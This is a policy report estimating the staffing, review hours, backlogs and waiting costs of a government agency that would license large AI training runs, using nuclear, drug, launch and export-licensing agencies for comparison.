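NRC publishes the hours it expects to spend on each large application. *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2024) estimated 27,000 staff hours and $4 million of contractors' work. *Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application Review Schedule and Resource Estimate* (2025) estimated 28,500 hours and $1.3 million for another new type of reactor.

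NRC finished the Kemmerer review in 18 months instead of the planned 27 and used 11 per cent fewer resources than it had estimated. If that saving applied to staff hours, the review took about 24,000 hours, the work of 11 people for a year and a half. NRC spent 8,000 of those hours on the environmental review, which leaves about 16,000 for safety. Reviewing a training run would involve little comparable environmental work.

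NRC had expected the environmental review to take 15,000 hours, which would have left 12,000 for the safety review. The safety review may therefore have run about a third over its estimate, although the two sets of figures may treat contractors' time differently. The estimates also exclude the public hearing, for which NRC allowed about 1,500 hours for Hermes, a test reactor planned by Kairos. They probably exclude work on the 13 technical reports too, since NRC's letter to TerraPower describes it as concurrent.

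NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the full rate for applicants at $337 an hour, which covers the reviewer's pay and a share of management, offices and other support. Applicants for advanced reactors pay $154 an hour, which covers only the pay and benefits of staff working directly on reactors. A review of 24,000 hours would cost $8.1 million at the full rate and $3.7 million at the lower one. NRC bases the rates on 1,481 productive hours per employee a year, close to the 1,500 assumed for BIS.

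In October 2026 NRC began to cap its fees for each type of application. For new reactors it published one cap at each hourly rate, and each consists of staff hours multiplied by the rate, plus contractors' costs. If the hours and contractors' costs are the same in both, subtracting one cap from the other gives the hours:

hours = (cap at full rate − cap at reduced rate) ÷ ($337 − $154).

For a construction permit, dividing the $8,327,000 difference by $183 gives about 45,500 hours. For smaller decisions, NRC published only one cap, and dividing that cap by $337 gives the most staff time it could pay for.

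| NRC decision | Fee cap at full rate | Staff hours covered |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a certificate for a transport package | $3,000 | 9 |
| Amend a reactor licence using a standard template | $59,000 | 175 |
| Amend a reactor licence in an emergency | $185,000 | 550 |
| Allow a large increase in a reactor's power | $1.8 million | 5,400 |
| Permit construction of a reactor | $18.3 million | 45,500 |
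| Approve a reactor design that builds on an approved one | $16.2 million | 45,000 |
| Approve an entirely new reactor design | $32.7 million | 88,000 |

These hours are upper limits, and the Kemmerer review took about half the limit for its category. NRC can set a lower cap for a particular application, but only after accepting it as complete, because applications vary in quality and complexity. Even so, the table shows that one agency can spend ten hours on some decisions and tens of thousands on others.

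NRC can publish such figures because it analyses the hours its staff spend on licensing. It does this every two years for its flat fees, using a five-year average. BIS keeps no comparable record.

### New drugs

The FDA spent $290.4 million in fiscal 2024 reviewing 76 applications for novel drugs and biological products, according to its *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The average, $3.8 million, would pay for about 11,300 hours at NRC's full hourly rate, or about 9,500 to 15,000 hours if an FDA reviewer's hour costs between $250 and $400. The application fee, which FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists at $4.6 million for fiscal 2027 when clinical data are required, is a poorer guide to the work because it helps fund the whole drug-review programme.

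The FDA normally takes ten months for a standard review and aims to finish 90 per cent of priority reviews within six. For novel drugs, both periods start once it has accepted the application for filing. The agency has never tracked the cost of priority reviews separately, so it assumes that they cost 1.67 times as much as standard ones, the ratio of ten months to six. On that assumption, a standard review costs $2.8 million and a priority review $4.7 million. In research that the agency cites, this multiplier ranges from 1.48 to 2.35, which would make a priority review cost between $4.5 million and $5.1 million.

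A faster review can take more total hours. The agency could put more people on the same work, but a larger team spends more time coordinating, and a short deadline leaves less time to wait for the right specialist. A training regulator with a 90-day limit, like the one in S. 5616, should expect some of the same extra hours.

Drug reviewers also work from the results of completed clinical trials, and a training regulator would have no equivalent before a run. An application to start training is more like a request to begin testing a drug in people, and the FDA's $290.4 million excludes the cost of reviewing those requests. The drug figures are therefore a better guide to reviewing a finished model than to reviewing a training plan.

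### Rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial space launches, and its reviews cover a range of subjects similar to those a training regulator would face. FAA's *1000 space operation Fact Sheet* lists policy, the payload, safety, airspace use, financial responsibility and environmental effects. According to FAA's *The Star Power Behind a Commercial Space Launch License*, the agency has up to 180 days to decide once it accepts an application. Time spent getting an application accepted does not count towards the limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost eight weeks to accept the Kemmerer reactor application before its detailed review began.

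FAA (2024) counted 148 licensed operations in fiscal 2024, and Daleo, a reporter for the aviation magazine *Flying*, puts the next year's total above 200. These are totals of launches and re-entries, not licence decisions. Under the current rules, as FAA describes them, one licence can cover many flights with different vehicle configurations and launch sites. Dividing the office's staff time by the number of flights would therefore greatly understate the work that goes into each licence.

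The FAA's 180-day limit gives only a rough idea of how much work a review takes. Four reviewers who spent the whole period on one application would work about 3,000 hours in total, but the FAA may well assign fewer people or have them split their time between several applications. Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* reports that some companies have criticised how long reviews take and called for more resources for the FAA office.

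### Three depths of review

The comparisons suggest that a single average would be misleading for training runs, so the estimates use three depths of review. A document check takes about 10 hours, a technical review about 300, and a full safety case about 5,000. In a full safety case, the developer submits a structured argument that the run is safe, and officials test the evidence for it. The division of hours among tasks is a judgement, since no agency has done this work.

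| Task | Document check | Technical review | Full safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant and declared compute | 3 | 20 | 100 |
| Methods and data | 4 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Likely capabilities | 0 | 60 | 700 |
| Security | 1 | 40 | 600 |
| Conditions and decision | 1 | 40 | 500 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 20 | 400 |
| Testing the model | 0 | 40 | 1,700 |
| Total hours | 10 | 300 | 5,000 |

A ten-hour document check suits a small run that uses a listed method. Ten hours is within the range for an export licence and close to the nine hours that the NRC's cap allows for renewing a transport certificate. In that time, the reviewer could read the developer's final report but not visit the data centre or test the model. If a treaty also required inspectors on site, as the MIRI draft does, their hours would be additional.

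A technical review would take two people about five weeks, or 300 hours of work in total. It suits a medium-sized run with an unfamiliar feature, or a large model for a narrow purpose. The total falls between the NRC's caps for a template amendment and an emergency amendment. Reviewers could question the engineers, sample the data and run a standard set of tests, but they would mostly have to accept the developer's own account of what the model can do.

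The estimate of 5,000 hours for a full safety case assumes that the regulator already knows the developer, and that the developer is training a larger model with familiar methods. The nearest comparison is NRC's cap of about 5,400 hours for a large increase in a reactor's power, because the regulator already knows the reactor and its operator and only has to examine what changes at a larger scale. The estimate may be low, because a new model may differ from its predecessor more than a reactor does after such an increase.

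For a new developer or a substantially new method, 10,000 hours is more realistic. That is slightly below the average for reviewing a novel drug and well below the roughly 16,000 hours that NRC seems to have spent on the safety review for Kemmerer. S. 5616's 50 specially appointed staff could have completed 15 reviews a year at 5,000 hours each, or seven at 10,000 hours each.

Each of these figures covers work on a single application, but a regulator's staff also write rules, answer questions and do research. The NRC expected to collect $188 million in fiscal 2026 for reviews, inspections and other services to particular companies. At the full hourly rate, that would pay for about 560,000 hours, roughly a quarter of the hours its direct staff were expected to work.

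### First applications and later ones

Reviewers learn from each application, and NRC's caps indicate how much time this could save. NRC allows 88,000 hours to review a reactor design with no earlier approval, and 45,000 for one that builds on an approved design. The same subtraction gives 85,000 hours for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor if neither the design nor the site has been approved, and 40,000 if both have. Earlier approvals therefore save about half the work, but still leave a cap of 40,000 hours or more.

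Kairos's two applications fit this pattern. NRC took 18 months to review the first Hermes test reactor and only ten to review Hermes 2, and the second review used 43 per cent fewer resources than estimated. The review of the second small reactor from NuScale, an American company, used only 8 per cent fewer resources than estimated. NRC describes that design as partly based on NuScale's first.

Some of NRC's recent savings have other causes. NRC says it has cut its estimates of staff hours by about 35 per cent while still meeting safety standards, and credits a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order aimed at speeding up its work. In the Kemmerer review, its lawyers read only the parts of the safety evaluation that staff considered riskiest, and the environmental statement was about a third of the usual length. Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing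 review times, official says* that AI has also helped. A training regulator could copy some of these practices from the start, but it would need enough experience to know which parts of a review it can safely shorten.

Repetition would probably save less time in reviewing the largest training runs than in reviewing reactors. A reactor company wants to build the same design many times, whereas an AI company trains a new model because it wants something different from the last one. The regulator would have to judge each new model's capabilities and test it, and those two tasks take almost half of the 5,000 hours.

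A new training method could remove most of the work saved by having reviewed a company before. If a company that had always trained on a fixed collection of text proposed a system that keeps learning from its own actions, the reviewers' record of how ability rises with size would no longer be reliable, the conditions from earlier licences might not fit, and some tests would need replacing. Reviewing that application could take as much work as reviewing the company's first. Kemmerer was the first power reactor application to use a new method of safety analysis, which may be one reason its safety review seems to have exceeded the estimate.

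More capable models also take longer to test, even when the method stays the same. A tester can check an answer to a short question in seconds, but may need hours to work out whether an agent's week-long project involved anything dangerous.

Repetition should save much more review time at low thresholds, where many applicants would use the same few recipes. The regulator could give an unfamiliar recipe a 300-hour technical review, add it to the list if it passed, and spend ten hours on a document check for each later run that used it. But if one application in 20 was novel enough to need the technical review, the average would still be about 25 hours, and more than half of all review time would go to those novel applications.

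## How many reviewers each kind of regime would need

Dividing total review hours by the productive hours of one employee gives the minimum number of reviewers. A realistic estimate also allows for later work on the same licences and for some spare time:

staff = (applications × review hours + additional hours) ÷ (productive hours per employee × share of time kept busy).

Productive hours are the most reliably known term. NRC calculates them from the hours its staff record, excluding leave, holidays, training and general administration. The result was close to 1,500 in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026.

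Estimates of the number of applications are fairly reliable at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because few companies can afford runs that large. At 10^22 FLOP they are close to guesses, ranging from 600 to 75,000 a year. The figures for review hours are a judgement based on reviews of reactors, medicines and export licences.

Additional hours cover amendments, appeals and any monitoring not already included in the review hours. This report assumes they equal 20 per cent of review hours, which is a guess, as no agency has published a figure that fits training runs. The regulator can choose how much of its reviewers' time to fill. This report assumes 80 per cent because applications arrive unevenly, and a fully occupied office would fall behind whenever several came in together.

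### Four worked cases

The fourth column of the table gives the simple minimum, at 1,500 hours per employee. The last column allows for the 20 per cent of extra work and the spare time, which together raise each result by half (1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5).

| Applications a year | Hours each | Total hours | Reviewers, minimum | Reviewers, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 27 | 40 |
| 500 | 400 | 200,000 | 133 | 200 |
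| 30,000 | 10 | 300,000 | 200 | 300 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 3,000,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

A regulator would receive roughly twenty applications if it licensed only the largest models and gave each model a single licence. Five hundred applications is close to the middle estimate for runs above 10^24. The third case is close to BIS's caseload and licensing staff. The last case has the same caseload, but each application takes a reviewer about three weeks, so the office needs ten times as many people.

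Under the realistic assumptions, each reviewer completes 1,000 hours of initial review a year. In all the estimates below, the number of reviewers needed is therefore the total review hours a year divided by 1,000.

### Reviewers at each threshold

The next table applies the rule to the worldwide application volumes estimated earlier. Runs above 10^26 get a 5,000-hour full safety case, and runs between 10^24 and 10^26 get a 300-hour technical review. Smaller runs average 25 hours, assuming that 19 in 20 use a listed method and need only a document check.

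| Threshold (FLOP) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 75 | 225 | 600 |
| 10^25 | 80 | 260 | 740 |
| 10^24 | 100 | 380 | 1,460 |
| 10^22 | 110 | 540 | 3,260 |
| 10^22 to 10^24, with larger runs banned | 10 | 50 | 500 |

In the middle case, the 45 runs above 10^26 account for 225 of the 540 reviewers needed at the lowest threshold, although they are fewer than 1 per cent of the applications. Only 18 of the 45 runs lead to a release, and the rest are restarts, failures and large experiments. If the regulator required a full safety case only for those 18 and gave the other 27 a technical review, it would need 98 reviewers for the 45 runs instead of 225. It would have to rely on developers to say in advance which runs they hoped to release, and it would have to review a run again if the plan changed.

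An American regulator that received three-quarters of the world's applications would need about 170 reviewers at 10^26 in the middle case, more than three times the 50 specially appointed staff in S. 5616.

### Managers, lawyers and inspectors

A licensing agency needs enforcement and management staff as well as reviewers. Excluding its office on foreign communications technology, BIS had 481 funded positions in fiscal 2024. GAO counted 218 of them in Export Administration, the licensing side, and 247 in enforcement, which leaves 16 for central management. BIS therefore has about 2.2 positions for each one in Export Administration. Applying that ratio to the middle estimates gives an agency of about 500 people at 10^26, 830 at 10^24 and 1,200 at 10^22. The office for a halt would have about 110 people, not counting the inspectors that the MIRI draft would put in data centres.

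The ratio is probably too low for a new agency. If only half of Export Administration's staff review licences, it doubles to 4.4. BIS can also get some legal and administrative help from the Commerce Department, which an independent regulator would have to provide for itself. At NRC, where inspectors already count as direct staff, the full cost of the work is still 2.2 times the pay and benefits of direct staff.

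BIS's enforcement side is also growing much faster than its licensing side, Export Administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) shows that Export Administration received $35 million of the bureau's $117 million defence-related budget in fiscal 2024, and estimates $41 million of $239 million for fiscal 2026. Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, asked Congress in July for 370 more enforcement positions, for a total of 669, but only 38 more for Export Administration. Those 38 would be engineers who also testify in criminal cases, according to *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, an article from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The request would apparently bring the whole bureau to 1,077 positions, about four times as many as Export Administration would have if that office has otherwise stayed the same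 size.

A regulator of very large training runs might need less enforcement than BIS, because few sites have enough chips and their owners are well known. A regulator with a 10^22 threshold would need more than BIS, because 16 chips in an office can complete a run of that size in under three weeks. The ratio of 2.2 is therefore more plausible at the top of the range, and a ratio of four at the bottom. At a ratio of four, the agency for a 10^22 threshold would have nearly 2,200 people in the middle case.

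### Which inputs matter most

For the 10^26 threshold, setting every input to its middle value gives 225 reviewers. The table below varies one input at a time and keeps the others at those values.

| Input | Range tested | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 15 to 120 | 75 to 600 |
| Review hours per application | 2,000 to 10,000 | 90 to 450 |
| Additional hours, as a share of review hours | 10% to 50% | 205 to 280 |
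| Share of time kept busy | 90% to 65% | 200 to 275 |
| Productive hours per employee | 1,600 to 1,400 | 210 to 240 |

Applications and review hours, the two inputs the regulator knows least about, affect the number of reviewers far more than the other inputs do. The regulator can reduce its uncertainty about hours by timing its first few reviews. The number of applications depends on the statute, above all on the threshold and whether each run needs its own licence.

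Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 raises the middle estimate from 45 applications to 550. If the law required a full safety case for each, the office would need 2,750 reviewers instead of 225. To handle 550 applications with 225 reviewers, it would have to cut the hours for each review by 92 per cent. The NRC's figures for repeat reviews suggest savings of about half at most.

An agency may also save only a limited amount by working faster internally. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) argues that the cost of reactor licensing comes mostly from formal exchanges between the applicant and the regulator. It cites NuScale, whose licensing effort cost $500 million and involved 4,000 formal requests for information. Agency staff have to write each request and assess the answer, however quickly they can search their own files.

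Shorter reviews for smaller runs would avoid most of the extra staffing that a lower threshold requires. If each run between 10^24 and 10^26 gets 300 hours of review, lowering the threshold a hundredfold raises the number of reviewers from 225 to about 380, and an efficiency gain of 40 per cent would cancel the increase. A legislature that lowers the threshold needs to let the regulator vary the depth of review, because if the statute prescribes one procedure for everyone, the staff must grow in line with the applications.

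The number of reviewers needed for runs below 10^24 depends mainly on how many of those runs use an unfamiliar method. The middle estimate of 540 reviewers assumes one in 20. Each percentage point above that adds about 19 reviewers, because 65 more applications a year need 300 hours instead of ten. One in 20 is a reasonable guess under a halt that restricts research, but it is optimistic for a regime that lets research continue, since developers make many of their smaller runs to try something new. If half of the runs below 10^24 were unfamiliar, the office would need almost 1,400 reviewers.

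### The effect of general authorizations

Even under a general authorization, the regulator would have to know that the exempted runs exist and check a sample of them to see whether they qualify. Suppose it spends half an hour registering each exempted run and audits one in 20 for 40 hours. That averages 2.5 hours per run. The audit rate is close to that of BIS, which checks about six shipments abroad for every 100 applications it processes.

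The first two columns of results below assume that every run takes the same time to review. The last column uses the 2,000 applications expected under a halt, of which 100 involve unfamiliar methods, and assumes that the regulator exempts the routine runs first.

| Share of runs exempted | 30,000 runs at 100 hours | 30,000 runs at 10 hours | 2,000 runs under a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 300 | 49 |
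| 50% | 1,540 | 190 | 42 |
| 90% | 370 | 98 | 36 |
| 99% | 104 | 77 | 11 |

If each of the 30,000 runs takes 100 hours to review, exempting 90 per cent of them from individual licensing shrinks the regulator from an agency larger than the NRC to a medium-sized office. The reduction is smaller when a review takes only ten hours, because registration and audit then take a quarter as much staff time as the review. If 99 per cent of runs are exempt, nearly all the remaining staff work on the exempt runs.

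Exempting 90 per cent of runs under a halt reduces the number of reviewers needed by only about a quarter, because the exempted runs take just ten hours each to review and the 100 unfamiliar runs that take most of the time still need a decision. Exempting 99 per cent reduces the number much further, but only because 80 of those 100 runs would then go ahead unreviewed. A general authorization reduces the workload most where the law would otherwise require long reviews of routine runs, which a sensible regulator would not do anyway.

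The audit figures assume that developers register. NRC also issues general licences, which let a company hold certain radioactive devices without applying individually, and not every holder registers. NRC budgeted $6.9 million in fiscal 2026 for a budget line covering both unregistered general licensees and its uranium recovery programme, up from $4.3 million the year before. It does not recover that money from fees. A training regulator would have the same difficulty with small developers who do not know about the rule, and finding them could take longer than auditing those who register.

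Exemptions also give a developer whose run is just outside the authorized class a reason to describe it as inside, and the regulator learns of the mistake only if it audits that run. Raising the audit rate from one in 20 to one in five would increase the average time per exempted run from 2.5 hours to 8.5, almost as long as a document check.

### Published estimates for AI regulators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the closest published estimate, which is that the government of a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. The middle estimate of 225 reviewers at 10^26 agrees with that, although the two figures come from different methods.

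Stein and colleagues counted the auditing staff in other American industries and scaled the numbers to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. Aviation has about 1,800 auditors, or 29 per billion dollars of revenue, which scales to 600 to 900 for AI. The same method gives 100 to 200 auditors based on medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They acknowledge that the method is limited because revenue does not necessarily track the demand for audits. If AI revenue grew to $100 billion, the aviation ratio would give 2,900 auditors even if developers trained no more models than before.

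Their second method is more useful here. They asked 11 specialists at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profit evaluators how many people it would take to audit one model. For a future in which the risks are high, the answers allow 10 to 100 people for a month on each of four kinds of test:

- experts trying to get dangerous help from the model
- attempts to draw out harmful behaviour with special software or access to the model's internals
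- studies of how people use it
- studies of its effects on society

Together, the four would take 40 to 400 person-months, or 5,000 to 50,000 productive hours. The earlier estimate of 1,700 hours for testing is far below that range. It is closer to practice in 2024, when, by the specialists' estimate, studies of use and of social effects each took at most about five people working for a month. If testing takes as much work as the specialists expect in future, testing the 18 releases in the middle case would require 90 to 900 people. The range rests on only eleven answers, and a licensing office might leave out studies of social effects, but the survey suggests that 5,000 hours for a whole safety case is more likely too low than too high.

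Stein and colleagues would have private auditors do much of the remaining work, such as checking a company's management and running standard tests, while officials run the most sensitive tests. If private auditors took over the whole security review, the regulator could save up to 600 of the 5,000 hours, minus the time it spent supervising the auditors.

Proposals for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models but does not license them, give an idea of costs. CAISI's budget is about $15 million a year. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million to do everything the government has assigned it, or $26 million for a limited version. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at $350,000, so the $52 million in its plan for four main areas of work would pay for about 150 people. Computing, contractors and support staff make up most of the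 rest. According to the Cato Institute, a draft bill called the Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it oversee independent organisations that verify AI systems. Cato thinks this would cover CAISI's expected costs with a generous margin.

At $350,000 each, the 500 people estimated for a licensing agency with a 10^26 threshold would cost $175 million a year, about twice IFP's figure for CAISI. The difference is reasonable, since CAISI doesn't decide licences and has no enforcement staff. With a 10^22 threshold, the agency's 1,200 people would cost about $420 million a year. That is close to the $450 million BIS has requested for fiscal 2027 and less than half of NRC's current budget of $972 million.

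The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has estimated the cost of smaller additions to existing agencies. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) budgets for ten employees at $240,000 a year each for a bill that would make exporters build security measures into the supply of AI chips. They would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) gives a higher figure for specialists: $390,000 a year, including operating expenses, for each of the 25 technical experts that BIS could hire under that bill.

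Duties that only involve reporting need even fewer people. CBO (2026) expected five employees for a bill on sharing information about foreign entities that illicitly access American AI models. The bill would still cost $35 million over about five years, presumably because its online platforms cost more than the staff. CBO (2024) expected three employees for a bill that included a voluntary process for tracking AI security incidents. A notification system for training runs could probably start with a staff of that size if they didn't have to examine the notices closely.

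### Whether the workload is manageable

Reviewing the largest runs individually is a small task by government standards. An agency of 500 people would be smaller than BIS was in 2024, and its 225 reviewers would be about a seventh of NRC's direct staff. At NRC's full rate of $337 an hour, a 5,000-hour review costs $1.7 million, or 1 per cent of the $170 million needed to train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

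Developers would already have done some of the work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that a company plans such a run at length and does internal checks before starting. It suggests that governments first require notice of these runs, then ask for a structured safety case, and perhaps eventually require approval. An agency that followed that path could measure how many hours its reviews take before any developer had to wait for a decision.

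For small runs, review is expensive relative to training. A ten-hour document check costs about $3,400, a fifth of the $17,000 needed for a run of 10^22 FLOP. A 300-hour technical review costs $101,000, about six times as much as the run. If the regulator charged for its time, most small developers with a new idea would give up or train without a licence. Lawfare warns that overbroad AI licensing rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies or halt progress unnecessarily, but also that licensing needs a regulator with enough resources. A low threshold makes it hard to address both concerns, because most applicants could not afford a review thorough enough to catch a dangerous method.

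It could also become impossible to hire enough reviewers. If the office received 75,000 applications, the high estimate, and half of the runs below 10^24 used unfamiliar methods, it would need about 12,600 reviewers, eight times NRC's direct staff. Even the middle estimate of 7,000 applications would require more reviewers than the number of positions BIS has requested for the whole agency.

People who call licensing feasible usually have in mind a few dozen runs by a few companies, while critics often describe a rule that reaches start-ups and universities. Each group is right about the regime it describes. The MIRI draft is unusual because it combines the lowest threshold with the smallest licensing staff. It can do so only because it bans the largest runs and most new methods, which would otherwise take up nearly all of the reviewers' time. Its inspectors, who would need access to every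 facility with more than 16 H100s, could easily outnumber its 50 reviewers.

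## Processing times, backlogs and the cost of waiting

A regulator with enough reviewers for a year's applications can still keep developers waiting for months, because applications arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save idle hours from a quiet month for a busy one. Developers of the largest training runs may be holding billions of dollars' worth of chips while they wait.

### Cases pending

A simple rule called Little's law connects the length of the wait to the size of the backlog:

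cases pending = arrivals per day × average days in process.

Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains why Little's law holds. An application that waits ten days adds one to the pending count on each of those days, so the daily counts add up to the same total as all the applicants' waiting days. The law holds over any period, whatever order officials take the cases in.

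BIS processed about 84 applications a day in 2025 and took 62 days on average, which implies about 5,200 cases pending at any time. In fiscal 2023 it processed 104 a day and took 38 days on average, which implies about 3,950. The backlog grew by almost a third while the number of applications fell by a fifth. To return to a 38-day average with applications arriving at the 2025 rate, BIS would have to cut the backlog to about 3,200. This would take a little over three months if it again decided 104 cases a day while receiving 84.

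The backlog is probably larger than 5,200 cases, because BIS's average leaves out those that are still undecided. Zheng surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council in July 2026 (*Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*) and found that 31 per cent had licences pending for one to two years. The council represents companies that trade with China and want faster licensing, so its respondents are not typical exporters.

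An average can also hide long waits for a small group. Semiconductor Industry Association data cited in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* put the average processing time for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan at 76 days in the first half of 2025. The problem could be much worse for training runs. Suppose a regulator with a 10^22 threshold received 7,000 applications, took a year to decide each of the 45 largest and ten days to decide each of the rest. Its average would be 12 days. Little's law holds for each class of application separately, so the regulator could publish the backlog and the wait for each size of run. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require BIS to report the median processing time as well as the average, and the number of cases on hold without action.

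### Why waits grow when reviewers are busy

Suppose one reviewer handles every case, applications arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue,

average total time = average review time ÷ share of time the reviewer is idle.

A reviewer who is busy 80 per cent of the time is idle for a fifth of it, so an application takes five times as long as the review itself. At 95 per cent, it takes 20 times as long. An application that needs ten days of review would then take 200 days, 190 of them spent waiting for the reviewer.

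Small staff losses can therefore cause long delays. An office that is 80 per cent busy becomes 95 per cent busy if it loses about a sixth of its capacity. If it loses a fifth, it has no spare time and the queue keeps growing. *Queueing Theory and Modeling* (Green) gives the example of an emergency room where ten patients arrive each hour and each clinician can treat two an hour. Five clinicians could match the average arrival rate, but the hospital needs at least six to keep the queue from growing. A letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) partly attributes licensing delays to the Commerce Department's loss of roughly 20 per cent of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, and BIS may have lost a different share of its licensing staff.

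Applications wait much less when a team shares one queue than when there is a single reviewer, because they wait only if every member of the team is busy. The table gives the average total time as a multiple of the review time, under the same assumptions about arrivals and reviews.

| Share of time busy | One reviewer | Ten reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
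| 95% | 20 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Even a big agency, however, could review only a few of the largest runs at once. A 5,000-hour safety case would occupy 20 people for about two months, so the 225 reviewers estimated for a 10^26 threshold would form only 11 such groups. With ten groups, an application would take an average of 73 days, including time in the queue, if the groups were busy 80 per cent of the time, 102 days at 90 per cent and 161 days at 95 per cent. Smaller groups would take longer on each case. Eleven people, about as many full-time staff as the Kemmerer reactor review required, would need 111 days for 5,000 hours of work even if they started at once.

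Document checks should involve almost no queue, because any of several dozen reviewers could take the next case. If developers still waited months for a ten-hour check, the cause would probably be a persistent overload, a shortage of one kind of specialist, or a senior official who had to sign every decision. When one official must sign everything, every case waits for that person, however many reviewers there are. This may have delayed the chip exports that seemed stuck at BIS's final approval stage.

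The model also assumes that applications arrive one at a time, independently and at a steady rate. Green finds this reasonable for emergency rooms, where one patient's injury is usually unrelated to another's. It fits AI companies poorly, because there are only a few of them, they watch each other's releases, and they receive new generations of chips at about the same time. If applications always arrived in threes and a single reviewer were busy 80 per cent of the time, the average total time would double from five times the review time to ten. Reviewing applications strictly in order would make the bunching worse, because each company would want to file before its competitors, perhaps before finishing its plan.

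Interruptions have lasting effects for the same reason. After a 35-day government shutdown, BIS's licensing staff could promise only to take submissions in the order received, according to FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog*. If applications had kept arriving throughout such a shutdown, an office that was normally 80 per cent busy would need 140 days after reopening to clear the backlog, and one that was 95 per cent busy would need almost two years.

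### Waiting and the pace of AI development

Epoch AI's forecast assumes that the largest training runs last about 100 days, so a 62-day review would lengthen the time from planning a run to finishing it by more than half. On the middle estimate used earlier, a leading developer releases a model that needs such a run about every four months. If a company had to finish each step before starting the next, 62 extra days would reduce its releases from three a year to two, and 180 extra days would reduce them to just over one. In practice companies prepare several models at once, so most of the wait could overlap with other work.

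Training plans also go out of date during a long review. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, methods available 62 days after the application would get about 20 per cent more out of the same amount of computing. After 180 days the gain would be about 70 per cent. Developers would want to amend their plans, and if each amendment restarted the review, some applications would never catch up with current practice. The regulator could avoid some of these restarts by letting developers switch between methods it had already approved.

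### The cost of an idle cluster

The most expensive kind of waiting is a cluster of chips with nothing to do:

cost = number of chips × 24 hours × days × price per chip-hour.

At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 62 days costs about $300 million. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Those prices raise the cost to about $410 million and $525 million. It would have been close to $1 billion in the second half of 2023, when the index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was $6.62.

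Whatever the price of chip time, the wait would cost more than the training, because the same 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, less than half the time they would have stood idle. Each idle day costs about $6.6 million, nearly four times the $1.7 million cost of a full safety review. Running the 500-person agency estimated for a 10^26 threshold would cost about as much in a year as leaving one such cluster idle for 27 days. On these figures, it would be foolish to save money by employing so few reviewers that they are busy 95 per cent of the time.

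Developers would seldom lose the full amount. They could apply before the chips arrived, or use the cluster to serve customers, generate synthetic data or run experiments below the threshold. They could also rent it out, as The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports some companies are doing, although the rental market has weakened. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply in November. A developer that recovered 80 per cent of the chips' value would lose about $80 million over 62 days instead of $410 million. Small developers that rent by the hour could wait for the licence before renting anything.

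These alternatives work best when the developer knows how long the review will take. If it applied 62 days ahead and the decision took 180 days, the cluster would be available for 118 days before training could begin, at a potential cost of $780 million. Applying six months ahead would avoid that, but the developer would have to settle its plan that early. In the CSIS survey, 85 per cent of exporters said they already allowed for licensing delays when planning sales, and several had given up on some opportunities because the timing was too unpredictable. Several had also hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out the status of their applications. Smaller companies are less able to pay for such access, and they would be at the same disadvantage when applying to train a model.

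### When a deadline passes

A statutory deadline can limit the wait, but its effect depends on what happens when the regulator misses it. The law can treat the application as approved, treat it as refused, or send it to a higher authority.

American gun sales show the danger of automatic approval. A licensed dealer may complete a sale if the FBI has not finished the background check within three business days. In 2015 a man bought a pistol this way and used it to kill nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The FBI later acknowledged it should have stopped the sale. Automatic approval is less risky for drug trials. A company may begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, but early trials usually involve few patients and the agency can stop them later.

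A regulator could also stop a training run after it had begun, so automatic approval would be less final than it was in Charleston, but it would still let many large runs start unreviewed. With ten groups of reviewers busy 80 per cent of the time, the queueing model predicts that about three in ten full reviews would miss the 90-day deadline, or about 13 of the 45 applications expected each year at 10^26. If the groups were busy 95 per cent of the time, almost two-thirds would miss it. Officials would probably prevent some automatic approvals by rushing the last stages of review or refusing any application they could not finish in time, but neither would improve the decisions.

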